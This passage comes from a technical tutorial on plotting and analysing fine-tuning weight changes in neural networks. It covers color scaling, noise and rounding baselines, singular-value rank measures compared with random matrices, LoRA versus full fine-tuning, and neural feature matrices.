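Another option is to divide the change by its noise, meaning how much it varies between repeated training runs. Altaf fine-tuned two small models twice each on instruction data, using a different random seed and data sample each time. The cosine similarity between the two runs' weight changes was 0.19 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.42 for SmolLM2-360M. If each change is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part that is equally large in both runs, the cosine equals the shared part's fraction of the change's squared size. By this estimate, 81 percent of the squared size of the Qwen model's change was specific to the run, so the color of a single cell in its heatmap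 would depend mostly on the seed and the sample.

With several runs from the same reference, a researcher can average each weight's change across the runs and divide by the standard deviation of that change. The result highlights weights that change consistently, even if they change only slightly. This method requires several times as much training, and in a matrix with millions of entries, some weights will look consistent by chance.

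The color range should be symmetric around zero, with a neutral color in the middle. Plotting software often stretches the colors from the smallest value to the largest instead. If the changes run from −0.002 to 0.010, the neutral color then stands for 0.004, and weights that didn't change look as if they had decreased.

A few extreme values can also make most of the plot look nearly uniform. If the largest change is 50 times the typical one and sets the color range, the typical change is fewer than three colors from the middle. Setting the color limits at the 99th percentile of the absolute changes avoids this, but the caption should mention that the largest 1 percent share the end colors.

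When several heatmaps appear together, using the same color range for all of them shows differences in size, while using a separate range for each shows differences in pattern. In OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8 percent and reinforcement learning changed them by 0.3 percent. If the heatmaps share a range that extends to three times the typical fine-tuning change, that change is about 43 colors from the middle of the color scale, and the typical reinforcement learning change is about one color from the middle.

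In Python, the first three steps take only a few lines:

```
W0, WT = reference.float(), later.float()     # convert to fp32
cosine = (W0 * WT).sum() / (W0.norm() * WT.norm())
zeros  = (reference == later).float().mean()  # share of identical entries
dW     = (WT - c * W0).numpy()                # c = surviving share of W0
limit  = np.quantile(np.abs(dW), 0.99)
plt.imshow(dW, cmap="RdBu_r", vmin=-limit, vmax=limit)
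```

### Step 4: Order the rows and columns, then shrink the matrix

When the rows or columns have a meaningful order, it's usually best to keep it. For example, the inputs of a first layer may be pixels, and in an attention layer the rows that belong to one head (a group of units that work together) are next to each other.

Zhu and colleagues did this when they plotted how many of their five reinforcement learning runs had changed each weight. The picture had bands along the rows of the query, key and value matrices, and along the columns of the output matrix. Separate plots with lines at the head boundaries showed that the share of changed weights varied within heads as well as between them. Shuffling the rows would have broken the wide bands into thin, scattered lines. (These heatmaps record only whether a weight changed, so a weight that moved by one rounding step looks the same as one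 that moved much further.)

The order of neurons in an ordinary hidden layer is arbitrary, and sorting them can make a pattern easier to see. The outer product of strength 3 from the earlier example, whose entries are all +0.003 or −0.003, looks like a fine, irregular plaid in the original order. Sorting its rows and columns by the signs of its two patterns groups the entries into four solid rectangles.

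But sorting can also create a pattern from noise. Suppose we sort the rows and columns of a 1,000 by 1,000 random matrix by their values in its strongest singular direction. The entries have a standard deviation of 0.032, and this direction contributes only about 0.002 to a typical entry, so the full-size heatmap still looks random. Shrinking the heatmap by averaging over blocks of 16 by 16 entries reduces the rest of the noise to about 0.002 but preserves the direction's contribution. In the corners, where the extreme values meet, that contribution is several times larger than the remaining noise, so the shrunken heatmap would have two red corners and two blue ones. To avoid this, we can take the order from other information, such as the units' activations or a separate training run.

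Shrinking is often unavoidable. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries, and in a picture 1,024 pixels wide, each pixel has to represent a block of 16. If the software simply keeps every fourth row and column, a stripe one row wide has a three in four chance of disappearing. Combining the entries in each block is more reliable, but the method determines which patterns remain:

| Pattern in the full matrix | Average | Root mean square | Largest absolute value |
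|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise of typical size v | v/4 | v | about 2v |
| Large patch, every entry equal to v | v | v | v |
| Outer product with entries of +v and −v, in random order | v/4 | v | v |
| Single row of entries equal to v | v/4 | v/2 | v |
| Single entry equal to v | v/16 | v/4 | v |

Averaging the entries in each block brings out large patches of the same sign, because it shrinks the noise but not the patches. It doesn't help with an unsorted outer product, which it shrinks as much as the noise. The root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared entry, discards the signs but shows where the changes were large. The largest absolute value keeps isolated changes, though in a noisy matrix every block contains a fairly large value by chance.

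When resizing a plot, it's also better to combine the weight changes before turning them into colors. Resizing the finished image blends the colors of values that the color range may already have clipped.

### Step 5: Draw the same picture for a random matrix

People easily see stripes and clusters in noise, so the heatmap should appear beside one of a random matrix with the same shape and Frobenius norm as ΔW. The random matrix should go through the same sorting, shrinking and color scaling. If the corners in the sorted example appear in both heatmaps, they come from the plotting method.

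Altaf used two kinds of random matrix for numerical comparisons: the difference between two independent initializations of the same model, and a matrix of Gaussian random numbers. Their stable ranks were almost the same for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Both kinds also work for comparisons in heatmaps.

Shuffling the entries of ΔW gives a stricter comparison because it keeps every value, including the zeros and the extremes, and changes only their positions. Shuffling only within each row also preserves differences between rows. If ΔW still looks more structured than the row-shuffled version, the pattern isn't only due to some rows changing more than others.

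A plot of very small changes needs a baseline that shows how much difference rounding alone could produce. Altaf simulated this by adding an independent random error to every weight in both checkpoints, up to half the gap between neighboring bf16 values. For a weight of 0.02, the difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of about 0.00005, or 0.25 percent of the weight. This is nearly as large as the 0.3 percent change from reinforcement learning in OLMo 2 1B, so a heatmap of that change could show mostly rounding error. The simulation somewhat overstates the problem, because a weight that barely moves usually rounds to the same value both times.

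A pattern must look different from noise, but that isn't enough to link it to particular training data, as the two unrelated OLMo models showed. A researcher also needs a heatmap from the same model after similar training on other data. Altaf therefore fine-tuned models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code. The next section covers the results for rank.

### Differences between steps and between neurons

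Subtracting the initial weights shows the net change since training began. To see when a change happened, we can instead plot the difference between two checkpoints k steps apart, W(t + k) − W(t). Consistent movement grows in proportion to k, while independent random movements add up only as √k, so a wider gap makes consistent changes easier to see but their timing less precise.

Rounding is especially troublesome when plotting step-to-step changes because the differences are so small. In the models that Miahi and Belilovsky trained, more than 98 percent of the bf16 weights were identical even eight steps apart. A heatmap of that difference would be almost empty, and the few colored cells would mostly show which weights had crossed a rounding boundary. Step-to-step plots therefore need the fp32 master weights.

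Norms can help identify which training steps to compare. *Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Gabella, 2019) tracked the weights of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units as it learned to recognize handwritten digits. For about 27 passes through the data, the weights moved slowly and the network assigned every image to the same class. Then the weights leading to the ten output units began to separate, the norms of the first hidden layer's weights rose sharply, and accuracy jumped from 10 to about 40 percent. Comparing the weights from before and after that jump would show much more than comparing two steps before it.

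Gabella also plotted differences, but between neurons at the same training step instead of between steps. The weights of individual neurons in the first hidden layer looked fairly uniform when plotted as images. Gabella then took neurons with similar weights and subtracted one neuron's weights from another's. In a grid of these differences, digit shapes emerged from white noise as training went on, and in the last row a 1 gradually turned into a 3 and then a 0.

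The method worked because nearby units had moved largely in parallel, so subtracting one from another removed their shared movement and left their differences. The initial weights added little noise in this network because their standard deviation was only 0.000001. With a standard initialization, the subtraction would combine the noise from both units, so each unit's initial weights would have to be subtracted first.

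*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows heatmaps of single weight updates at eight points in training. The model is one matrix that learns to link 100 queries to 100 answers, and some queries appear more often than others. Separate runs started from zero weights, small random weights and random weights 1,000 times larger.

A bright cell on the diagonal of these heatmaps means the update strengthened the link between a query and its correct answer. With plain gradient descent, the brightness depended on how often a query appeared. With Muon, the diagonal was more even, so the model learned rare and common links at a similar pace. Starting from the large random weights made Muon's updates noisier, but they stayed mostly diagonal.

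The diagonal is visible only because Li and colleagues changed the coordinates before plotting. In their model, each query and answer is a vector of 100 numbers, and they used these vectors to convert every update into a table with one row per answer and one column per query. The query vectors and answer vectors are two independent random sets of perpendicular directions. An update whose table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere would therefore have irregular entries with a typical size of 0.1 in the original coordinates, and its heatmap would look like noise. They could make this conversion because they had built the task themselves. They point out that the right coordinates for a practical model are typically unknown.

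## The low-rank structure of fine-tuning changes

Researchers often summarize a fine-tuning change by its rank, the number of independent directions it contains. Some describe these changes as low rank and others as nearly full rank. Much of this conflict disappears when each measurement is compared with its noise baseline, the value the same measure takes on a random matrix of the same shape. It helps to know how large the changes are before counting their directions.

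### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Altaf measured thirteen pairs of released models, each made up of a model and a later one trained from it. The table gives the Frobenius norm of each weight change as a fraction of the norm of the earlier weights. The last column gives the typical color shift in a heatmap that spreads 256 colors over three standard deviations on either side of zero.

| Pairs | Size of the change | Typical color shift |
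|---|---|---|
| Seven base and instruction-tuned models | 1.2–12.7% | 0.5–5 colors |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 4 colors |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference training | 0.4% | 0.2 colors |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 0.1 colors |
| Three code and math specialists | 89–156% | 38–67 colors |

Heatmaps of the instruction-tuned models look the same before and after fine-tuning, because a typical cell shifts by at most about five steps on a 256-color scale, which is hard to see in a speckled image. After OLMo 2's preference training or reinforcement learning, most cells would not change color at all.

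The specialists trained on far more data, and most of their cells change color visibly. The heatmaps from before and after training could both still look like static, but comparing them cell by cell would show little resemblance. The two code models' weights changed by 89 and 92 percent. If those changes had been unrelated to the original weights, the cosine similarity with the base model would have been about 0.74. It was at most 0.60, so training probably canceled part of the original weights, as weight decay does.

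Training a model to reason step by step can also change its weights substantially. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) measured released models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that supervised fine-tuning changed their weights by 0.6 to 29 percent. The four largest changes, between 19 and 29 percent, all came from training for reasoning. Reinforcement learning or preference training after supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by only another 0.03 to 0.7 percent.

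### Plotting one direction at a time

In symbols, the singular value decomposition of a change is

```
ΔW = σ₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂·v₂ᵀ + σ₃·u₃·v₃ᵀ + ...
```

Here σ is a direction's strength, u its output pattern and v its input pattern, with the strongest direction first. Each term has the same shape as ΔW, so it can have its own heatmap. For the combined change from two training examples in the first section, the pieces are

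```
  Combined change         Strongest direction       Second direction
-0.08  -0.06  -0.08       0.00  -0.06  -0.08      -0.08   0.00   0.00
-0.08   0.03   0.04       0.00   0.03   0.04      -0.08   0.00   0.00
 0.04  -0.06  -0.08       0.00  -0.06  -0.08       0.04   0.00   0.00
```

The middle heatmap is a plaid with a blank column, and the right one has a single colored column. In Python, the decomposition takes one line:

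```
U, S, Vt = np.linalg.svd(dW, full_matrices=False)
first  = S[0] * np.outer(U[:, 0], Vt[0])   # matrix to plot
energy = S**2 / np.sum(S**2)               # share held by each direction
```

For a large matrix, each of these heatmaps again has a plaid pattern. A bright row marks an output that the direction affects strongly, and a bright column marks an input that strongly activates it. If no row or column stands out, the plaid is fine-grained and may look like static at low resolution. The heatmap contains only the information in u and v, so bar charts of u and v along its edges are often easier to read.

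Each heatmap needs its own color range. In one of Altaf's fine-tuned models, the strongest direction held on average 4.2 percent of the energy (the sum of squared entries) of a weight-change matrix. Its typical entry was therefore about a fifth as large as that of the whole change (√0.042 ≈ 0.2). A heatmap of the whole change would mostly show the other directions.

Every singular direction of a random matrix produces a plaid, so a plaid alone is not evidence of learning. The direction's strength, measured by its singular value, matters more. If the entries of the change have typical size s, an m by n random matrix with entries of that size has a largest singular value of about s·(√m + √n). Directions above this value are stronger than noise of the same total size would produce. In the thirteen released pairs, Altaf found an average of 22 to 243 such directions per matrix, depending on the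 model.

When two directions have equal singular values, any rotation of their two patterns is an equally valid decomposition, and when the values are close, a slight change in the weights can mix the patterns. Their separate heatmaps then mean little, but the heatmap of their sum is stable. This problem is common among weak directions, whose singular values lie close together.

### Five measures of rank

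In the strict sense, nearly every change from full fine-tuning has full rank, because none of its singular values is exactly zero. Researchers therefore use softer measures. Two quantities help to define them:

```
pᵢ = σᵢ² / (sum of all σ²)     a direction's share of the energy
qᵢ = σᵢ  / (sum of all σ)      its share of the summed singular values
```

Suppose a change has ten singular values, one equal to 6 and nine equal to 2. Its energy is 36 + 9·4 = 72, and the strongest direction holds half of it. The measures give very different answers:

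| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest | 10 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ·ln qᵢ) | 9.1 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 9 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 3.6 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁, the same as the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm | 2 |

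If all ten singular values were equal, the 90 percent energy rank would be 9 and the other measures would all be 10. The measures differ for the uneven spectrum because they weight its strongest direction differently. The threshold count gives that direction the same weight as any other, while the stable rank depends only on its share of the energy.

Altaf points out that several of these measures belong to one family, the Rényi ranks:

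```
R(α) = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1 − α))
```

R is the number of nonzero directions at α = 0 and the participation ratio at α = 2, and it approaches the stable rank as α goes to infinity. For any matrix, R stays the same or falls as α increases, so a stable rank below the participation ratio is not evidence about fine-tuning. It is more informative to compare a fine-tuning change with noise on the same measure.

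### The value for noise

The noise baseline for stable rank has a simple formula. A random m by n matrix with entries of typical size s has a squared Frobenius norm of about s²·m·n and a spectral norm of about s·(√m + √n), so

```
stable rank of noise ≈ m·n / (√m + √n)²
```

For a square matrix, this is a quarter of the maximum possible rank. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, also has matrices of 4,864 by 896 and 128 by 896, for which the formula gives 49 and 53 percent. A stable rank of 25 percent would therefore match noise in a square matrix but be about half the noise value in the other two shapes. Altaf checked the formula against the difference between two random initializations of the model, and it was accurate to within about one percentage point for every shape.

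The other measures don't reach 100 percent for noise either. For a large square random matrix, random matrix theory predicts a threshold count of about 99 percent of the maximum, an entropy effective rank of 80 percent, a 90 percent energy rank of 51 percent and a participation ratio of 50 percent. An energy rank of half the maximum is therefore not evidence of structure on its own, since pure noise produces the same value.

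### How fine-tuning compares with noise

Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and feedforward matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M for three passes over 10,000 instructions with example answers. The table shows the average rank across the matrices, as a share of the maximum rank. The gap is the percentage by which the rank of the change falls below that of noise.

| Measure | Qwen change | Qwen noise | Gap, Qwen | Gap, SmolLM2 |
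|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% | 5% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% | 17% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% | 78% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% | 93% |

The spectrum of the fine-tuning change has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. In the Qwen model, the strongest direction holds 4.2 percent of the energy, compared with 0.6 percent for noise, but the tail holds most of the energy. Measures that count directions mainly reflect the tail, while stable rank reflects the strongest directions.

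The result doesn't depend on a single unusual direction. With the strongest direction removed, the stable rank of the Qwen change is 12.6 percent, compared with 44.0 percent for noise treated the same way. The threshold count does depend heavily on its cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 10 percent of the largest singular value widens the gap to noise from 2 to 18 percent.

Noise is a weak baseline because trained weights aren't random. The pretrained Qwen weights have a stable rank of 17.8 percent, well below that of noise but above the fine-tuning change's 9.7 percent. In SmolLM2, the figures are 14.0 percent for the weights and 2.5 percent for the change. On average, fine-tuning changes are more concentrated than the weights they modify, but in the last matrix of each Qwen feedforward layer, the two are about equally concentrated.

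The released models follow the same pattern:

| Change | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, instruct | 97.1% | 8.6% | 35.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M, instruct | 96.4% | 3.9% | 35.6% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, instruct | 95.9% | 7.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruct | 99.0% | 28.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 96.9% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98.9% | 12.4% | 34.2% |
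| Qwen3-8B | 98.0% | 8.2% | 37.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | 93.9% | 8.0% | 33.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference training | 90.8% | 1.2% | 33.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 92.2% | 1.3% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 98.1% | 19.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 98.7% | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 20.0% | 43.2% |

The very low stable ranks of OLMo 2's last two stages are hard to interpret because rounding affects such small changes. Only 13 percent of the directions in the preference-training change were stronger than anything rounding alone produced in Altaf's simulation. The share was 3 percent for the reinforcement learning change and above 90 percent for most of the other pairs.

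The specialists don't differ from the instruction-tuned models in a consistent way. The change in Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B is more concentrated than that of the instruction-tuned model of the same size, while the changes in the two 1.5-billion-parameter specialists are much less concentrated.

Qi and colleagues report stable ranks as plain counts. For supervised fine-tuning, the average over a model's matrices ranged from about 11 to 382. They don't give the stable rank of random noise for comparison, but a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with seven or eight billion parameters, has a stable rank of about 1,024, so even 382 is well below noise of that size.

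### Controls for the training data

A concentrated change from instruction tuning could be a sign of what the model learned about following instructions. To test this, Altaf fine-tuned the same two models on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on the Wikipedia articles with the words of each one in random order. Each run used the same optimizer settings and about the same number of training tokens. These are the stable ranks of the changes:

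| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Python code, as many steps as instructions | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia with scrambled words | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Python files are long, so with the same number of tokens, the code run took fewer than half as many steps as the instruction run. A separate row for code therefore shows the results with matched steps. Matching the steps required about 2.6 times as much code, and the resulting change was less concentrated in both models.

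In both models, the weight changes from instruction tuning have a similar stable rank to those from training on ordinary text. In SmolLM2 the stable rank for instruction data lies between those for Wikipedia and code, and in Qwen all three are nearly the same. Repeating each of these SmolLM2 runs with a new seed and data sample moved its stable rank by at most 0.03 percentage points, which is less than the small differences between datasets, so the data does affect the shape of the spectrum.

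Scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated changes. In SmolLM2, a single direction held 21 percent of the energy on average. Altaf suspected that this direction mainly made frequent words more likely, but in the later layers the strongest directions from instruction and code training were also related to word frequency. The result remains unexplained, but it means that a low stable rank can't be treated as a sign that the model learned something useful from the training data.

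Altaf used a stricter control for preference training. The first run trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. The control run used the same pairs but swapped the labels in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favored the better answer 65 percent of the time and the control 51 percent. Yet the weight changes in the two runs were the same size, and their stable ranks were 5.3 and 5.5 percent.

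Two changes can have matching spectra but different directions, so Altaf also measured the overlap between the spaces spanned by each change's 16 strongest output patterns. Identical spaces have an overlap of 1, and random ones have an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04. In SmolLM2, the overlap was 0.34 to 0.51 between two runs on the same kind of data and 0.12 to 0.13 between runs on different datasets (instructions, Wikipedia and code). The data therefore affected which directions changed more than it affected the shape of the spectrum.

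But this overlap ignores signs, so it can't distinguish the real preference run from the control. It was 0.27 between those two and 0.28 between two real runs. The ordinary cosine similarity between changes, which depends on sign, was 0.084 between the two real runs and 0.040 between the first real run and the control. Between the second real run and the control, which shared only 16 percent of their pairs, it was 0.001. This suggests that the entries of ΔW contain information about the preferences that the spectrum lacks, although the evidence comes from one model and one control run.

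### LoRA and the case for low rank

The idea that fine-tuning changes are low rank comes largely from LoRA, which adds a low-rank product B·A to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain less than 1 percent as many numbers as the full matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to experiments by Aghajanyan and colleagues, in which training a small number of parameters was enough to reach 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. LoRA's inventors then hypothesized that low-rank solutions exist.

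LoRA's success supports the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes have low rank, but it can't show whether full fine-tuning produces such changes, because LoRA's changes have low rank by construction. A task may have many solutions of different ranks, and full fine-tuning may find one of higher rank.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) measured how full fine-tuning on code and mathematics changed the weights of Llama-2-7B. Capturing most of the energy in these changes took 10 to 100 times as many directions as typical LoRA ranks provide, and the number grew as training continued.

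How closely LoRA matched full fine-tuning also depended on the rank, the task and the amount of data. After instruction tuning on code with LoRA, the model solved 35.8 percent of a set of programming problems at rank 16, 41.7 percent at rank 64 and 49.8 percent at rank 256, compared with 49.7 percent after full fine-tuning. In mathematics, rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning, with 62.4 percent compared with 64.2. But when the model was trained on 20 billion tokens of code, even rank 256 fell short, with 22.4 percent compared with 26.3.

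Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well, they can change the weights in different ways. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the strongest singular directions of a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. After LoRA, they often found "intruder dimensions", strong new directions that resembled none of the original ones. Full fine-tuning almost never put such a direction among the ten strongest.

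LoRA probably produces intruder dimensions because it concentrates the whole change in a few directions, so each can be strong enough to stand out against the pretrained weights. Consistent with this, the intruder dimensions disappeared in a model trained on mathematics with a LoRA rank of 2,048. Where they did appear, weakening them after training restored much of a model's ability to predict its pretraining text, with only a small loss on the new task.

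Papers have continued to describe fine-tuning changes as low-rank. *LoRE-Merging* (2025), which combines several fine-tuned models into one, builds on the observation that these changes often have a limited number of dominant singular values. This is compatible with the high ranks that Biderman and colleagues found, because a spectrum can have a few dominant values and a long tail. A high-rank change can still be less spread out than noise. In Altaf's Qwen model, 90 percent of the energy is in 54 percent of the possible directions, which is far more than a typical LoRA rank but less than the 72 percent expected for noise.

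### The rank of a single edit

The rank of a change can also depend on how much the model has to learn. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained small language models (31 million parameters, six blocks, width 256) from scratch on artificial facts, such as "relationship 2 of subject 125 is object 48". They then used full fine-tuning to change selected facts, mixing in unchanged facts so that the models would keep them.

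Fine-tuning a model to change one fact produced a low-rank weight change, with fewer than 40 directions capturing 95 percent of its energy. By comparison, a random 256 by 256 matrix needs about 156 directions to capture 95 percent. Changing ten facts sharply raised the rank of the weight change in many of the matrices, even when all ten facts had the same old value and the same new value.

The rank of the change from full fine-tuning was a poor guide to the rank that LoRA needed. Rank 32 was enough for LoRA to make ten identical edits, even though full fine-tuning changed the weights in far more directions to make them. Ten different edits required a rank of at least 64. Fine-tuning fewer blocks lowered the rank of the change, in some cases by a factor of ten, and the edits often still succeeded. Many different changes can therefore produce the same edit, and their ranks partly reflect how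 much of the network was trained. These models are tiny and their facts have no natural language around them, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models.

### When the rank of the raw weights stays the same

All the measurements so far apply to ΔW. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, instead computed the entropy effective rank of the full weight matrices in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The effective rank hardly differed between the two versions. For example, it was 935 in both for one attention matrix in Qwen3-14B. They took this as evidence that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, is superficial and mostly draws on abilities from pretraining.

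Altaf repeated the measurement on two of the same pairs and confirmed the result. Post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13 percent in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06 percent in Qwen3-8B. But random weight changes as large as the real ones also changed the effective rank by at most 0.5 percent in all seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

This is less surprising given the size of the change, which in Qwen3-0.6B is 12.7 percent as large as the weights. If a change of that size is unrelated to the weights, the new Frobenius norm is √(1 + 0.127²) times the old one, an increase of only 0.8 percent. Large singular values can't move much either, because adding ΔW shifts each singular value by at most the spectral norm of ΔW.

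The random changes had a drastic effect on the model's behavior. Altaf tested Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Change in effective rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base plus a Gaussian random change (two draws) | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% (first draw) |
| Base plus the real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
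| Instruction-tuned | 64.5% | 0.13% |

The base and instruction-tuned models used different prompts, each in its usual format. Many answers from the damaged models ran into the length limit, but even the finished ones were right only 7 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the base model. Effective rank can therefore stay nearly constant whether training ruins a model or produces a useful assistant, so it can't show whether post-training is superficial. Altaf adds that the test doesn't show post-training to be deep either. The test also covers only one model and one task.

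In the row with the real singular values, the random change has the same spectrum as the real one, so all five rank measures of ΔW are identical for the two. Their opposite effects on accuracy must come from their directions, which do not affect any measure of rank.

Real post-training did differ from noise in one respect, because it changed the effective rank of the weights 1.6 to 3.8 times less than a random change of the same size. This sign of structure is visible only in comparison with the random baseline. Qi and colleagues found similar stability in the raw weights, whose singular values before and after the 29 percent change had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. They conclude that post-training mostly reorganizes how a model uses its pretrained weights. However, they point out that the largest singular values dominate this cosine, and they do not report how an equally large random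 change would affect it.

### An edit based on effective rank

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Their method, Timber, decomposes the change from base to instruction-tuned weights and keeps the strongest k directions, where k is the effective rank of that change. It shrinks or removes the rest, which moves the model slightly back toward the base model. They report average gains of 0.4 to 1.7 points on five benchmarks across seven models. The largest gain for Qwen3-0.6B was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 23.7 to 28.8 percent.

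The effective rank of a fine-tuning change is close to that of noise, so the method keeps most of the change's directions. In Qwen3-0.6B, it leaves 83 percent of them untouched, and these hold 98.9 percent of the energy. Altaf found that shrinking the remaining directions to a fifth of their strength had no detectable effect on the model's GSM8K accuracy, whereas shrinking the entire change to about 75 percent of its size raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

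In Altaf's tests on GPQA-Diamond, Timber's edit changed accuracy by less than one point. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the uncertainty was about three points either way and a small gain remains possible. Altaf's prompts and length limits also differed from those of Wu and colleagues. Shrinking the whole change lowered average accuracy on the benchmark by about three points, though the uncertainty range included zero.

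## What a weight change shows about learned features

The spectrum of a weight change shows how many strong directions it has, but not what they do. A direction might help a network recognize wheels, make common words more likely or have no useful effect. To find out, a researcher has to connect the direction's input and output patterns to something outside the matrix, then test whether the network's behavior depends on that direction.

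### Giving rows and columns a meaning

*Visualizing Weights* compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program. Someone reverse-engineering the program must first work out what each variable stores, and hidden layers pose the same problem. A bright cell in a heatmap of ΔW might show that unit 87 now responds more strongly to unit 212, but this means little until the reader knows what both units represent.

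Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or combination of units. *Visualizing Weights* applies it to the input weights of a car-detecting unit in the image classifier InceptionV1, one position at a time. The resulting images show that the unit responds to windows above wheels.

A researcher can interpret a singular direction of a weight change in a similar way. When the layer receives activations x, a direction with strength σ, input pattern v and output pattern u adds this to the layer's sums:

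```
σ · (v·x) · u
```

v·x measures how strongly an input activates the direction, so sorting many inputs by v·x shows what the direction responds to. Both ends of the list matter because reversing the signs of u and v together gives the same direction. To find the direction's effect, the researcher can add a little of u to the layer's sums and record which network outputs change.

The inputs should come from outside the training data. In the worked example from the first section, v is (0, 0.6, 0.8), so v·x is 5 for the first training example and 0 for the second. The first example activates the direction most because its own activations created that direction, so the result doesn't show whether the network learned something general.

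In deep layers, *Visualizing Weights* multiplies the weight matrices of neighboring layers to connect a unit to earlier units that are easier to understand. This ignores the activation functions between the layers, so it can hide real connections. For example, some units detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. The two cases cancel in the multiplied weights, so these units appear not to depend on fine texture.

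A striking pattern can also come from the architecture. In image models that average over all positions after their last convolutional layer, the weights in the final few layers form horizontal bands, regardless of what the individual units detect.

### The neural feature matrix

Researchers can use the neural feature matrix, WᵀW, without labeling a layer's outputs. The matrix has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the dot product of two columns of W. Reordering or rotating the output units leaves the matrix unchanged. If the inputs are pixels, researchers can plot the diagonal as an image that shows how strongly the layer responds to each pixel.

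Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, substitute W0 + ΔW for W and expand the product:

```
WᵀW = ΔWᵀΔW + W0ᵀΔW + ΔWᵀW0 + W0ᵀW0
```

They call the first term the centered neural feature matrix. The next two are cross terms, which involve both the change and the initialization. In the earlier 1,000 by 1,000 example, where training adds one direction of strength 3, the terms have these approximate sizes:

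| Term | Frobenius norm | Typical entry off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Change alone, ΔWᵀΔW | 9 | 0.009 |
| Each cross term | 3 | 0.003 |
| Initialization alone, W0ᵀW0 | 45 | 0.032 |

The learned pattern is easier to see in the full matrix than in the weights W, but it is still hard to see. The pattern's entries are about 28 percent as large as the off-diagonal noise in the full matrix, compared with 10 percent of the noise in W. The centered matrix contains only the pattern.

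### Comparing the pattern with what the network uses

A layer might respond strongly to an input that later layers ignore. The average gradient outer product shows which inputs actually affect the network's output. For each example, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's inputs. Then

```
G = average of g·gᵀ over the examples
```

A diagonal entry of G is large if the output is sensitive to the corresponding input. By the chain rule, g equals Wᵀ·b, where b holds the output's sensitivity to each of the layer's weighted sums. So G = WᵀKW, where K is the average of b·bᵀ.

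Radhakrishnan and colleagues had proposed that WᵀW and G become nearly proportional in trained networks. Beaglehole and colleagues measure this with the cosine similarity of the two matrices, which can range from 0 to 1, and add a centered version that uses only the weight change:

```
uncentered correlation = similarity of WᵀW and WᵀKW
centered correlation   = similarity of ΔWᵀΔW and ΔWᵀKΔW
```

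They demonstrate the idea on a task whose correct features are known. The network receives 32 random numbers and must compute

```
y = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁
```

The average gradient outer product of this function is zero except in the block for the first five inputs:

```
2  0  1  1  0
0  2  0  1  1
1  0  2  0  1
1  1  0  2  0
0  1  1  0  2
```

In a network with two hidden layers trained on 384 examples, the first layer's WᵀW and G had a similar block and a correlation of 0.93. When Beaglehole and colleagues replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the correlation fell to 0.53 and the block became hard to see. The match therefore depends on the layer's outputs lining up with what the later layers use.

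This network's first layer started with very small weights, so the block was visible without any subtraction. In a similar network with initial weights 100 times larger, WᵀW looked like the identity matrix, which is roughly what W0ᵀW0 looks like, and the relevant inputs were only faintly visible in G.

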